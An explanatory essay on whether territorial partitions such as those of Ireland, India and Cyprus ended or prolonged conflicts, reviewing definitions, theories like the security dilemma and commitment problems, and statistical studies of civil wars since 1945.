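# Whether territorial partitions ended conflicts or prolonged them

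## What counts as a partition, and what counts as success

Partition is the division of one state's territory between groups so that each side has its own government. Britain divided Ireland in 1920 and India in 1947, and the Turkish army divided Cyprus in 1974. Defenders of partition usually say it can end or prevent a war between communities that cannot share a state. Critics reply that a new border moves the fighting elsewhere or starts it. Political scientists have argued over the record since the 1990s, in good part because they differ on which divisions qualify as partitions, which kinds of violence matter, and how long a peace has to last to count as success.

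Some writers on artificial intelligence propose splitting territory or resources among groups with different values once there is superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. The history of partition is indirect evidence on whether such a settlement would last.

### Partition and the alternatives to it

The successor state is the new state or government that a partition produces, and the rump state is what remains of the original. When East Pakistan broke away in 1971, Bangladesh was the successor and Pakistan the rump. People who end up on the other group's side of the line form a stay-behind minority, such as the Catholics of Northern Ireland, who were about a third of its population when it was created.

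In a secession, a region leaves a state on its own initiative, usually along an existing boundary, as Bangladesh left Pakistan. O'Leary's *Debating Partition* (2006) distinguishes secession from partition, which it defines as "a fresh political border cut through at least one community's national homeland". This definition fits the lines that Britain drew through Punjab and Bengal in 1947 but not the exit of a whole province. A later version of the paper adds that the border must be meant to resolve conflict, and excludes minor adjustments such as those that follow a shift in a river bed.

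Chaim Kaufmann, the political scientist who made the best-known case for partition, defined it narrowly as a separation that both sides agree to or that a stronger third party imposes on both. He defined secession as the unilateral act of a rebel group. Sambanis (2000), in *Partition as a Solution to Ethnic War*, objected that Cyprus, one of Kaufmann's own cases, fits neither part of the definition of partition, because the line there came from a military victory by Turkey, which was a party to the conflict. In *What's in a Line?* (2009), Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl defined partition broadly as any outcome of a civil war that separates the territory of a sovereign state.

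The broad sense of "partition", which includes secession, is more useful for asking whether separation stops wars, because a successful secession leaves two hostile groups on either side of a border, as a border drawn by a boundary commission does. But it groups new borders drawn through mixed villages with secessions along old provincial boundaries, and there is little reason to expect the same amount of bloodshed from each.

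Two other arrangements keep the state intact. Autonomy is self-rule for a region within the original state, as Sudan granted to its Southern Region in 1972. Power sharing guarantees rival groups a part in governing one state, as the Cypriot constitution of 1960 did for Greek and Turkish Cypriots. In *Partition as a Solution to Wars of Nationalism*, Chapman and Roeder (2007) rank the territorial options by how many decisions about the disputed land and people a common government has the right to make: nearly all in a unitary state, many under autonomy, and virtually none after partition.

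Population transfer is the movement of people across a new line, by force, flight or agreement. In 1974, for instance, nearly 160,000 Greek Cypriots fled the invading Turkish army. Transfer often accompanies partition, which leads people to confuse the two, but either can happen without much of the other. The 1947 partition of Bengal left a minority of about 29 percent on each side. In the European states that emerged after 1919 and survived the Second World War, national minorities shrank from 25 percent of the population in the 1930s to 7.2 percent in the 1970s. O'Leary attributes only a small part of that decline to new borders, with genocide, expulsion and assimilation accounting for the rest.

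Sambanis at first included demographic change in his definition of partition, but the 2009 article dropped it. That was an improvement, because a researcher who counts only divisions that also sorted the population cannot tell whether the border or the sorting kept the peace.

### Recognition and consent

A de jure partition produces a new, internationally recognised state, as when Eritrea left Ethiopia in 1993. A de facto partition means separate rule on the ground without general recognition, as in Northern Cyprus since 1974. Chapman and Roeder reserve the word "partition" for the de jure kind, and they require each resulting state to have diplomatic relations with at least one permanent member of the UN Security Council. Read literally, this test would count Abkhazia's separation from Georgia as a partition from 2008, when Russia recognised Abkhazia but most of the world did not.

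Scholars disagree about whether recognition matters to peace. Chapman and Roeder think it matters a great deal, because the old government still has a claim to the territory if the new border is unrecognised. Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl see little theoretical reason to treat recognised and unrecognised partitions separately, because an unrecognised government rules its territory and can face rebellion much as a recognised one can. The choice drastically changes the number of cases. Chapman and Roeder count seven partitions after the civil wars since 1945. Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl count twelve on a strict list and twenty-two on a lenient one, out of 145 civil wars. With so few cases, the classification of one country can change a result.

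Partitions also differ in how they come about. Czech and Slovak politicians dissolved Czechoslovakia peacefully in 1993, whereas an army drew the line in Cyprus. Many cases lie in between. The political scientist Arend Lijphart proposed that a partition is acceptable if all the affected groups negotiate it, if it divides land and resources fairly, and if the resulting states are homogeneous or at least much less mixed than the old one. O'Leary thinks the first condition is almost impossible to meet, because people who live near the line will rarely consent even when their leaders do. He also finds that the division of Bengal met the other two conditions almost perfectly. Agreement among leaders is a weak predictor of whether a partition will be peaceful. The main Indian parties accepted the British plan in 1947, and an enormous number of people were still killed.

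### Five yardsticks

A partition can succeed by one measure and fail badly by another. Researchers and critics have used at least these five:

| Yardstick | What counts as failure | A case that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Return to civil war | The old government and the breakaway side resume full-scale war | Chechnya, separate in practice from 1996; Russia went back to war in 1999 |
| War between the new states | The successor and the rump state fight across the border | Ethiopia and Eritrea, 1998–2000 |
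| Residual violence | Killing continues below the level of war | The long insurgency in Kashmir, in its quieter years |
| New wars inside each part | Groups within the successor or the rump state fight one another | The Irish Civil War, 1922–23 |
| Deaths and flight during the division | The act of dividing kills or uproots people | India and Pakistan, 1947 |

Judging a partition only by whether civil war returns can be misleading. Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl point out that if a partition creates a recognised state and separates the groups completely, any later war between them is international by definition. A researcher who counted only civil wars would therefore credit Eritrea's independence with a lasting peace, despite the war of 1998. Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl avoid this by counting war between the new states as a recurrence. There seems to be no reasonable alternative, since reclassifying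 a war does not help the people fighting it.

Whether a partition counts as a success also depends on the threshold for violence. Sambanis counts a conflict as a civil war only if it causes more than 1,000 deaths in total. His later work with Schulhofer-Wohl also tracks residual violence, mainly through a database that includes conflicts with as few as 25 deaths in a year. Chapman and Roeder score outcomes as 0 for a new civil war, 1 for peace with smaller-scale violence, and 2 for no violence. These distinctions matter because a border might reduce one kind of violence but not another, since raids and riots need different conditions from a war between armies.

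Scholars disagree more deeply about whose fighting to count. Chapman and Roeder ask whether the parties to the original war stayed at peace *with one another*. Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl object that partition can create new enemies. They link the 1956 revolt of the Nagas, a people of India's northeast, to the 1947 partition of India, after which refugees displaced tribal communities from ancestral land. They also suggest that Pakistan's loss of Bangladesh may have hardened both sides in the war that broke out in Baluchistan, in western Pakistan, in 1973.

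The right standard depends on what partition is meant to achieve. If the aim is to stop two particular groups from killing each other, it is fair to count only later wars between them. If the aim is peace for everyone in the region, new wars must count too. But this wider count can lead to blaming the border for every later conflict nearby. The link between partition and the conflict in Baluchistan, for example, is a conjecture, and Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl treat it as one.

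The sharpest disagreement is over whether to count the violence of the division itself. Kaufmann defended the partition of Cyprus by arguing that ethnic violence killed only 12 people there between 1974 and 1998. O'Leary replies that starting the count after the division assumes the answer, and that the invasion that produced the dividing line killed some 6,000 Greek Cypriots and 1,500 Turks and Turkish Cypriots. For India, he gives credible estimates of 200,000 to 500,000 dead, mentions figures of up to two million, and says perhaps 15 million people moved, counting both directions.

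He is right to count these deaths, but the partition may not have caused all of them. Kaufmann blames the collapse of British authority for much of the slaughter in India. Even with an agreed death toll, nobody has a common unit for comparing mass expulsion now with a lower risk of war later.

### Two, five or fifty years

War recurrence means a return to full-scale war within a stated period after a war has ended. The choice of period can reverse the verdict on whether a partition succeeded. Statistical studies often use two years. Chapman and Roeder chose it because the longer the period, the more unrelated shocks come between the settlement and the result. Two years also covers the time when a new war is most likely.

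Judging a partition after only a few years can miss later wars. Eritrea's war with the Ethiopian government ended in 1991, and the peace still held two and five years later, but the two countries went to war over their border in 1998. Nagorno-Karabakh broke away from Azerbaijan in a war that stopped in 1994. It would also count as a success at two and five years, but Azerbaijan retook it by force in 2020 and 2023.

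Whether the partition of Ireland counts as a success depends almost entirely on the date at which it is judged. Two years after the partition of 1920, the southern state was in civil war, though over the treaty with Britain and not between Catholics and Protestants. In the 1950s, an observer could reasonably have considered the conflict settled, apart from sporadic attacks by republicans. By 1969, nearly fifty years after partition, mobs were attacking Catholic districts of Belfast and British troops were on the streets.

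Time does not always count against partition. Cyprus has had no further war since 1974, and Pakistan and Bangladesh have not fought since 1971.

However, a longer check makes it harder to tell whether the border caused the outcome, because so much else happens in fifty years (changes of regime, the end of the Cold War, the acquisition of nuclear weapons). It also becomes less clear what counts as the same war. One dataset records the fighting between Hutus and Tutsis in Rwanda from 1990 as a recurrence of the war of 1963, even though almost thirty years of peace and a change of leaders came between them.

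The period must also suit the explanation being tested. Chapman and Roeder argue that a recognised border gradually weakens the rump state's attachment to the territory it lost. Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl reply that such a change in identity would take a very long time. If they are right, two years of peace is almost no evidence for or against that part of Chapman and Roeder's theory.

### The missing comparison and the selection effect

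Anyone who says that a partition ended or prolonged a war is comparing what happened with what would have happened without the partition, which nobody can observe. O'Leary makes this objection to Kaufmann, whose defence of partition in Ireland, India, Palestine and Cyprus amounts to the claim that the conflict would otherwise have been worse. The same objection applies to O'Leary's own suggestion that transferring power to a single Indian government would have made Punjab's communities less afraid of one another.

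The usual substitute is to compare wars that ended in partition with wars that did not. Wars do not fall into these two groups at random, and the resulting distortion in the comparison is called a selection effect.

Medicine has the same problem. Suppose that 60% of severely ill patients and 10% of mildly ill patients die without treatment, and that a drug lowers the death rate among severe cases to 50%. If doctors give the drug only to severe cases, 50% of treated patients die, compared with 10% of untreated patients, so the drug appears harmful even though it helps. If the drug instead does nothing and doctors give it only to mild cases, 10% of treated patients die, compared with 60% of untreated patients, so it appears very effective.

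Both distortions seem to apply to partition. Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl find that it has been more common after very bloody wars with many displaced people, which makes the partitioned countries look like the severe cases. But it has also been more common in countries with higher incomes and fewer ethnic divisions, and their results associate both of those with a more durable peace. In those respects the partitioned countries are the milder cases. The raw totals don't show which bias is larger.

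Researchers can compare wars that led to partition only with wars that did not, matching them on measured factors such as income and bloodshed. Matching cannot account for the differences they have not measured, some of which are large. For example, a thousand miles of India separate Pakistan from Bangladesh, and in Cyprus the Turkish army acts as guarantor, meaning an outside power that deters or punishes breaches of a settlement. Peace in these places may be due more to the geography and the soldiers than to the partition.

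The choice of cases also limits what the study can show. Sambanis includes only countries that have had a civil war, much as research on treating an illness includes only people who have it. He leaves out peaceful divisions such as Czechoslovakia's because a country that never had a civil war cannot have a second one. The exclusion is sensible, but it means that his results concern partition as a cure for war and offer little guidance on whether it can prevent one.

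The prospect of partition may itself make a conflict more violent. O'Leary argues that a credible threat of partition gives armed groups a reason to expel their neighbours before the border is drawn, and he cites the view that the growing prospect of partition caused the violence in Calcutta in August 1946. If so, comparing partitioned countries only with equally violent ones misses part of the harm, because the expectation of a border caused some of the violence.

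## Theories of why separation should end a war, and why it might not

The record of partitions alone does not show whether the borders kept the peace, so the debate relies heavily on theories of why they should. Most of these theories start from fear or mistrust. Two groups may go on fighting even when both would prefer to stop, because neither can be sure it would survive peace.

### The security dilemma

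In a security dilemma, the steps one group takes to protect itself threaten another, giving each a reason to strike first. Scholars of international relations developed the idea for states, which have no world government to protect them. Posen (1993), in *The Security Dilemma and Ethnic Conflict*, applied it to groups inside a collapsing state, who no longer have police or an army they can trust.

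The security dilemma is most severe when neither side can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones, and when attacking works better than defending. Posen argues that both conditions tend to hold when a multi-ethnic state falls apart. Militias at that stage have few heavy weapons, so their strength depends mostly on numbers and solidarity. A group that rallies its members for self-defence is therefore also building the infantry it would need to attack its neighbours. The neighbours judge its intentions by what it did the last time nobody restrained it. They know that history mainly from family stories and nationalist speeches, so they usually assume the worst.

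Settlement patterns often give the attacker an advantage. Posen describes "islands" of one group in territory that another group controls. These are easy to besiege, and the group's members elsewhere may conclude that only a fast offensive can save them. Mixed settlement also favors small armed gangs, which can drive everyone out of a village but are too few to guard all of their own group's villages. A side that is stronger now but expects to lose its lead has a reason to fight early, during what Posen calls a window of opportunity.

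The war in Croatia shows how these pressures combine. During the Second World War nearly 500,000 Serbs and some 200,000 Croats died, many of them killed by the other group. In 1990 the new Croatian government reclassified its Serbs as a minority and asked them to take a loyalty oath. Serbs in Dalmatia held a referendum on autonomy behind armed roadblocks, and by October the Yugoslav army was seizing the heavy weapons of Croatia's territorial defence forces. Each side could describe its steps as precautions. Many Serbs in Croatia lived in scattered pockets that only an offensive from Serbia could reach, and Serbia's military lead was likely to shrink as Croatia built an army and won recognition. Serbia therefore had reason to attack soon. The Croats expected an attack, so they had reason to secede before they were ready.

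Posen did not recommend partition. He suggested that outsiders help rival groups reconcile their histories, arm the weaker side in some cases, and otherwise be ready to send large forces for a very long time.

### Kaufmann's case for moving people apart

Kaufmann (1996), in *Possible and Impossible Solutions to Ethnic Civil Wars*, drew a much more drastic conclusion from the same dilemma.

Kaufmann argues first that war hardens identities. In a war over ideology, people can change sides or keep quiet about their politics, but in an ethnic war, he says, fighters can easily recognise who belongs to which group, and they treat every member of the other group as an enemy. A Serb who despises Serb nationalism is still a target for a Croat militia, and only the Serb side will protect her. Stories of atrocities then help to mobilise everyone else.

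Once both groups have mobilised, each side has reason to drive the other's people out of the mixed districts it holds and to rescue its own people from those it does not. Kaufmann thinks that power sharing, rebuilding the state and encouraging a common identity all fail because they leave the two groups living intermixed, with villages still exposed to militias from neighbouring ones.

He concludes that the war cannot end until the two populations live in "defensible, mostly homogeneous regions". Once they do, neither side has stranded kin to rescue or an enemy population to expel, and any attack must cross a front that the other side can hold. He therefore argues that foreign governments should stop trying to restore mixed states after such wars and should protect people while they move.

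In this argument, separating people matters more than the legal status of the border. Kaufmann holds that partition without separation does not reduce killing, whereas a defensible enclave can keep the peace even if it is not a sovereign state. But as Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl point out, he and the political scientist Alexander Downes came to argue that the new borders also need legal recognition.

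Kaufmann (1998), in *When All Else Fails*, defends separation as the lesser of two evils, but only in the most extreme cases, where violence and mutual threat are so severe that massive bloodshed is all but certain. This restriction answers the charge that he wants to break up every country with an ethnic conflict, but his critics complain that he never gives a clear threshold. A foreign government would have to judge in the middle of a war whether the killing had gone too far to be stopped without separation.

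Mixed settlement may also be less dangerous than Kaufmann believes. A 2015 post on Duck of Minerva, a political science blog, argues that people who live among their enemies may avoid a fight because they are vulnerable, a restraint that a group concentrated in one region lacks. If so, moving groups into separate regions could make another war easier to start. Johnson (2010), in *Partition as a Solution to Ethnic Civil War*, treats the concentration of ethnic groups as a puzzle for the theory and considers the postwar balance of power important in explaining why violence returns.

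The political scientist Daniel Byman, who supports partition in some circumstances, has suggested that more mixing might even help, since no single group could then dominate. In support, Sambanis notes that civil war seems most likely in countries polarised between a few large groups and much less likely in very diverse ones. This supports Byman's suggestion only loosely, because it compares countries by how many groups they have, while Kaufmann's claim is about where the groups live.

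A defensible border might also do less than Kaufmann hopes. In *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, Rosato (2026) argues that great powers always face a security dilemma, which almost always drives them to compete. If the same is true of small new states, a defensible border could ease the dilemma but not remove it.

### The commitment problem

Groups may still fight when each side understands the other perfectly, because one side will later be strong enough to break a deal and cannot credibly promise not to. This is called a commitment problem. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, applied the idea to ethnic conflict in the 1990s. A government emerging from a civil war may sincerely offer a minority good terms, but the minority must usually disband its army as part of the deal, and afterwards nothing forces the government to keep its word. A minority that foresees this may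 prefer to fight while it still can.

Governments can break promises of autonomy. Eritrea, for example, joined Ethiopia in a federation in the early 1950s with its own government, but Ethiopia annexed it in 1962, and a long war followed. Such promises are especially fragile when a government makes them while it is weak, since everyone can see that its army may recover.

Powell (2006) argues that disputes over stakes that seem impossible to divide, such as a holy city, are also commitment problems. Two sides that cannot share a city could in principle draw lots for it, and both would do better on average than by fighting over it. They don't, because the loser of the draw could still go to war. Defenders of partition often say that sovereignty cannot be shared. If Powell is right, the indivisibility of sovereignty doesn't explain the war, and a solution has to address the parties' inability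 to bind themselves to an agreement.

An example with invented numbers shows when a border would help. Suppose a government and an armed minority dispute revenue worth 100, of which 20 arrives now and 80 later. A war costs each side 10, and the winner takes all the revenue still to come.

If the minority fights today, it has an even chance of winning. It can expect half of the 100 at stake, minus the 10 it would lose by fighting, or 40, and the government can expect the same. Peace would leave the full 100 to share, so there should be a deal that both prefer to war.

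However, peace requires the minority to disarm, after which it would win a later war only 10% of the time. If it then fought for the remaining 80, it would gain 8 on average and lose 10 in the fighting. The government knows that a disarmed minority would not fight, so it has no need to give it anything later, whatever it promised. The minority can count on at most the 20 available now, which is less than the 40 it expects from war, so it fights.

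If a defensible border lets the minority keep its army and its even odds of winning, a later war would bring it 30 (half of 80, minus 10), so the government has to leave it at least that much. If the minority also gets 10 of the 20 available now, it does as well as it would by fighting today. The government keeps 60, compared with 40 from war. Peace becomes possible because the minority no longer depends on a promise.

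Arrangements other than a border could also achieve this. The minority needs 20 later on top of the 20 now, and it can secure that if its chance of winning a later war stays at 37.5% or higher. Having its own militia inside an undivided state might be enough, and so might a foreign garrison that could be relied on to stay.

Not every minority poses the problem, either. If this one had only a 30% chance of winning today, war would bring it 20, and the government could buy it off immediately. *A Dynamic Theory of Secession* presents a formal economic model with a similar result. In the model, the group in power can always keep the peace with a small enough minority by offering it an acceptable share in every period, but conflict followed by secession can occur when a minority's share of the population is disproportionate to its contribution to the country's wealth.

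A badly placed border can bring the problem back. Suppose that whoever strikes first across the new line wins 70% of the time. Each side can then expect 46 from attacking, which is 70% of the 80 at stake minus 10 in losses from war. No split of 80 can give both sides at least 46, so each has reason to strike first, an example of the security dilemma. With these figures, peace is impossible once the first striker's chance of winning exceeds 62.5%. If a guarantor's troops raised each side's losses from war from 10 to 16, peace would be just possible even at 70%.

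The commitment problem is an argument for partition only if the new border preserves the weaker side's strength and does not reward a surprise attack. A border that winds around enclaves or leaves a narrow corridor between two halves of a state may meet neither condition.

### Sovereignty and the number of joint decisions

Chapman and Roeder think that writers such as Posen and Kaufmann pay too much attention to the military balance and too little to ordinary politics after the war. They argue that peace depends on how far national identities conflict, how many disputes turn into a contest over who has the right to decide, what means each side has to pressure the other, and whether either side expects to win.

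The second of these is the most distinctive part of the theory, and it explains why they classify arrangements by how many decisions stay with a common government. Two groups that share a government have to agree on taxes, cabinet seats and appointments, and partition spares them most of that. Autonomy doesn't, and it adds a constitutional dispute over who has the authority to make each decision. In the last years of the Soviet Union, for instance, disputes over economic reform and taxation became disputes over whether Moscow or the republics had the authority to decide.

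Partition also removes many ways of raising the pressure short of war. A regional government can withhold taxes, block decisions in the capital or organise protests there. Each of these steps takes few resources and tends to provoke a response, so a quarrel can escalate gradually. Once the two sides are separate states, they are left mainly with measures that take far more resources, such as blockade and invasion. Chapman and Roeder expect leaders to think harder before using them.

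Some scholars expect a new state to strengthen its people's sense of being a nation as the rump state's attachment to the lost territory fades. An autonomous region can also build monuments and teach its own history, but the central government still claims the region, so the two identities remain in conflict. A unitary state at least denies separatists control of schools and public offices, and their cause may fade.

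Chapman and Roeder rank four arrangements on each factor and average the ranks with equal weights. Partition has the lowest expected risk on identities, joint decisions and means of pressure, and ties with de facto (unrecognised) separation for the lowest on deterrence. Autonomy has the highest risk on the first three and ties with a unitary state for the highest on deterrence. De facto separation and a unitary state have similar average ranks, between the other two. The ranks are predictions from the theory, and the weights are equal for convenience. If deterrence mattered far more than the other factors, the theory would predict that partition and de facto separation do about equally well.

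They cite the rapid decline after 1991 in Russian support for claims to places such as Crimea as evidence that a rump state loses interest in territory it has lost. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, seven years after their article appeared. One case cannot refute them, because they claim only that identities are more likely to fade under partition than under the alternatives, but it suggests that support for a claim can decline and later return.

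Chapman and Roeder also disagree with the worked example about equal strength, in which even odds protect the minority because both sides know the odds. They argue that real leaders misjudge the odds, and that when two sides are evenly matched, both can easily believe they would win. They regard this as the most dangerous point for violence. Both sides should have learned their true strength from the war, but the creation of a new state and a new army makes the odds uncertain again. Partition can therefore improve defences while also making miscalculation more likely.

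### New minorities and wars between states

The oldest objection to partition is that it rarely separates people as completely as its defenders assume. Donald Horowitz, a leading scholar of ethnic conflict, wrote in 1985 that antagonists who cannot live together might do better in separate states, but warned in the same book that partition and secession were unlikely to make those states homogeneous or harmonious. The new majority may mistreat the new minority, as the old majority did. Radha Kumar, another critic, argues that partition leaves weak civil institutions that struggle to keep order.

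Robert Schaeffer argued in *Warpaths* (1990) that partition encourages further demands for partition and turns civil wars into wars between states. In a review of the book, Feffer (1991) called the first effect "Zeno's paradox of partition", after the Greek puzzle about endlessly halving a distance. For example, Pakistan was split from India, and Bangladesh later split from Pakistan.

Kaufmann replies that the notorious partitions went wrong because they were incomplete. In India, he says, the mistake was not dividing Jammu and Kashmir and sorting out the population there. Fearon (2004) makes two objections in *Separatist Wars, Partition, and World Order*. First, governments choose among partitions that are politically feasible, so showing that an ideal one would have worked does little good. Second, even a clean separation can leave a desire for revenge. Fearon cites the fairly clean de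 facto partition of Azerbaijan, which filled camps with displaced Azeris who were developing an ideology of return. His concern proved justified when Azerbaijan went to war in 2020.

Chapman and Roeder would reply to Schaeffer that war between states is a bigger and rarer step than the escalation it replaces. This is plausible, but a rarer war may also be larger, since both sides now have regular armies and foreign suppliers. Feffer accepts much of Schaeffer's criticism but observes, in partition's defence, that forcing groups to stay together has also caused enormous loss of life, as it did in Eritrea. The argument over new minorities and new wars is about which arrangement does less harm, and theory can't settle it.

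Another objection is that fear and mistrust may not be the main causes of war. Sambanis points out that leaders often fight to gain something, and that even Robert Jervis, who helped develop the idea of the security dilemma, has acknowledged that most contemporary civil conflicts involve predatory motives as well as fear. Moving people apart doesn't stop a neighbour from wanting territory. Sambanis argues that a new state facing a predatory rump state needs a robust outside guarantee, and that partition is therefore as vulnerable to broken promises as any other settlement. I would put this less strongly, because a border that is easy to defend makes conquest harder whatever the attacker's motive.

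Even after a war has begun, it can be hard to tell whether fear or ambition caused it. In 1993 Posen judged war between Russia and Ukraine unlikely, partly because most of the 12 million Russians in Ukraine did not live in small, vulnerable enclaves, so Russia could wait and protect them later if necessary. He warned that Russian nationalists might become more assertive once Ukraine gave up its nuclear weapons, and that Russia might consider preventive war if Ukraine found powerful allies. When Russia launched its full-scale invasion in 2022, Ukraine had no nuclear weapons and was moving closer to the West. The invasion could count as a preventive war in Posen's sense, though Russia's annexation of four more provinces looks more like conquest.

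Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl question whether ethnic wars are different from other civil wars, which also have commitment problems. Nothing in the worked example depends on ethnicity, and the armed minority could just as well be a peasant guerrilla movement that has to hand in its weapons. Yet few people propose dividing a country between its left and its right after a civil war. Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl also list conflicts between ethnic groups that ended without partition, including those in South Africa and Guatemala. Kaufmann's defence has to rest on his claim about identity, that people in an ethnic war cannot change sides and so cannot escape by submitting to the winner. If that claim is wrong, or true only of some ethnic wars, then the guarantees and power-sharing deals that end other civil wars are worth trying in ethnic ones too.

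### Rewarding violence with statehood

Fearon's main argument is that if powerful states support partition wherever the killing gets bad enough, they give separatists in other countries a reason to make the killing worse. He illustrates this with an extremely low threshold. Suppose a few militants on Staten Island, a borough of New York, began assassinating officials, and the world responded by giving the island a seat at the United Nations. That would encourage other separatists to use violence too. Fearon argues that a higher threshold creates the same incentive, except that rebels must commit more violence to reach it.

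Fearon's real-world example is Kosovo, where Albanians had long debated whether to resist Serbian rule peacefully or by force. In 1995 the Dayton agreement, which ended the war in Bosnia, gave the Bosnian Serbs something close to independence after a very violent campaign. The Kosovo Liberation Army then began a guerrilla war and deliberately provoked Serbian attacks, and NATO intervened on its side in 1999. The case fits the argument well, but Fearon acknowledges that the guerrillas also got weapons because order had collapsed in neighbouring Albania.

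Kaufmann dealt with the problem in a single sentence, arguing that secession brings so much hardship that only groups with no viable alternative attempt it. Fearon replies that a small faction, rather than the whole group, usually starts the insurgency. Its leaders hope to run the new state, while ordinary members of the group suffer most of the harm when the government retaliates. He adds that even a small increase in the incentive to rebel could matter because there are so many potential rebels. He counts 708 ethnic minorities that each made up at least 1% of their country's population in the 1990s. Members of at least 100 of them had taken part in significant rebellion since 1945.

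Sambanis, however, cites research finding that ethnic partition movements seldom spread from one country to another. Fearon also doubted that a conflict in one country would by itself set off conflicts elsewhere. In 2004 he was concerned that a change of policy by the great powers would alter the calculations of many groups at once. Research on past contagion provides little evidence about that, since the great powers have never adopted such a policy.

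Fearon also worries that if coalitions of strong states began to carve up weak ones, the weak states would have more reason to arm and to seek nuclear weapons. Since the 1950s the major powers have mostly refrained from changing borders by force. He compares this restraint to an arms control agreement, in which each state can spend less on its own defence as long as the others comply.

These objections apply mainly to partitions that outsiders impose. Fearon objects much less to partitions that the original state consents to, as Ethiopia did with Eritrea. He proposes that foreign governments press for a consensual partition only when a state refuses to meet agreed standards on the treatment of minorities, so that rebels would gain nothing from violence alone. He admits that rebels could still provoke the government into abuses to qualify.

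### Where the predictions differ

Kaufmann's original theory, the commitment problem and Chapman and Roeder's theory can all explain a peaceful partition. They disagree about which partitions should be peaceful:

| Arrangement | Kaufmann (1996) | Commitment problem | Chapman and Roeder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ceasefire line without recognition, with the groups fully separated | Peace, if each side can defend its territory | Peace, if neither side gains by attacking | More risk than with a recognised border |
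| A recognised border with large stay-behind minorities | Killing continues | Depends on whether the minorities have forces or a guarantor | Lower risk of renewed war between the original parties |
| Autonomy inside the original state | Can work if the region is defensible and mostly homogeneous | Can work if the region keeps enough strength to deter a breach | The riskiest arrangement |

Cyprus is a useful test of the first row because, since 1974, separation there has been nearly complete but recognition has not. Researchers can use statistics on civil wars to test all three rows, provided they record recognition and population separation as different variables.

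If predation matters most, peace should depend less on how clean the separation is than on whether the rump state grows strong enough to attack and whether a guarantor is there to stop it. Such a peace could last for decades and then fail when the balance of power shifts.

Fearon's prediction is the hardest to test in this way. If he is right, some of the wars that a partition causes break out in other countries, among groups that have learned what violence can win. Many of those countries will stay undivided, so a researcher who compares partitioned countries with undivided ones would count these wars against keeping states together, even though a partition elsewhere helped cause them.

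## Statistics on civil wars since 1945

Between 2000 and 2009, political scientists tested theories of partition against data on civil wars since 1945. Sambanis published the first of these tests in 2000 and found little support for partition. Chapman and Roeder reworked his data in 2007 and found strong support for it, as long as the new state won recognition. In *Partitioning to Peace* (2008), Johnson concluded that partition works when it separates the warring groups completely. In 2009, Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl reran the 2007 analysis and argued that its result came from coding mistakes and the wrong set of wars.

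| Study | Wars counted | Partitions counted | Outcome | Time window | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sambanis, 2000 | 125 | 21, recognised or not | Return to war; residual violence | Two years, with checks at five and ten | Little support for partition |
| Chapman and Roeder, 2007 | 72 | 7, recognised only | Any renewed violence between the original parties | Two years | Peace more likely after partition |
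| Johnson, 2008 | Civil wars that ended in partition, 1945–2004, compared with other ethnic wars | All of these, scored by how fully they separated the groups | Return to war; low-level violence | At least five years | No renewed violence after complete separations |
| Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl, 2009 | 145 | 12 (strict list) or 22 (lenient list) | Return to war, including war between the new states; residual violence | Two years, with a check at five | No reliable effect on return to war |

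### The first count

By Sambanis's count, war returned within two years after 5 of 21 partitions (24%) and after 27 of 104 other wars (26%). At five years the rates were 26% and 25%. If violence on any scale counts as a failure, the two-year rates were 48% after partition and 54% after other wars.

Eight of the 27 failures without partition were wars still going on when Sambanis wrote, so there was no peace to break. He included them because defenders of partition propose it as a way to stop ongoing wars. Excluding them lowers the failure rate without partition to 19 in 96, or 20%, and makes partition look slightly worse than the alternatives.

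Some of partition's five failures (Palestine, Croatia, Cyprus after 1964, Chechnya and Somalia) are also doubtful. Russia went back into Chechnya three years after the 1994–96 war, and serious fighting resumed in Cyprus in 1967, also after three years, so neither clearly belongs in a two-year count. In Somalia, the breakaway north, Somaliland, seems to have benefited from leaving, while war continued in the rest of the country. Without those three cases, partition's failure rate would be 2 in 18, or 11%. Re-examining only one side's failures would be unfair, but the calculation shows how much the rate depends on a few debatable decisions.

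Sambanis then used regression to estimate the effect of partition while holding fixed deaths and displacement, the length and outcome of the war, income, the size of the army and the country's ethnic make-up. After an ethnic war, partition lowered the estimated chance of two years without war by about 3 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of effects that fit the data, ran from 37 points lower to 30 points higher. For all civil wars, partition raised the estimated chance by 9 points, with a similarly wide interval. Removing Chechnya alone turned the estimate for ethnic wars from slightly negative to slightly positive.

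He concluded that the evidence did not support partition as a way to prevent future ethnic wars. That conclusion is fair, but the intervals are so wide that he could easily have missed a large benefit or a large harm.

Other factors had clearer effects. Ending an ethnic war with a treaty instead of a truce raised the estimated chance of peace by 12 percentage points, and a very destructive war lowered it by 18 points compared with a fairly mild one. Sambanis also found weak evidence that partition reduced residual violence, but that estimate fell by more than half when he measured a war's severity by deaths alone instead of by deaths and displacement.

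### Recognised partitions and complete separations

Chapman and Roeder started from Sambanis's list of civil wars because they thought it made the strongest case against partition. They dropped the non-ethnic wars and those still going on, and added two recent ones. Of these 72 wars, seven had ended in recognised partitions, which separated Pakistan from India, Israel from Palestine, Bangladesh from Pakistan, Namibia from South Africa, Eritrea from Ethiopia, and Bosnia and Croatia from Yugoslavia. Two years later, violence between the original parties had not resumed in any of the seven except Palestine.

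They analysed these cases with a probit model, a form of regression for yes-or-no outcomes. A positive coefficient means that peace was more likely under an arrangement than under a unitary state. The coefficient was 2.43 for partition, 0.82 for de facto separation and −0.39 for autonomy. For a war with a 50% chance of staying settled under a unitary state, a coefficient of 2.43 implies a chance of about 99% under partition. Only the partition coefficient was statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would produce so large a result less than 5% of the time.

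This is close to the order that Chapman and Roeder's theory predicts, with partition safest and autonomy most dangerous. But as Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl point out, the gap between partition and de facto separation is not itself significant. The 2007 results are therefore weak evidence that recognition matters, even if they hold for separation in general.

Chapman and Roeder anticipated the objection that their choice of cases had produced the result, so they reran the model on all civil wars, ethnic or not, and then again with Sambanis's original definitions of the variables. Partition remained statistically significant both times.

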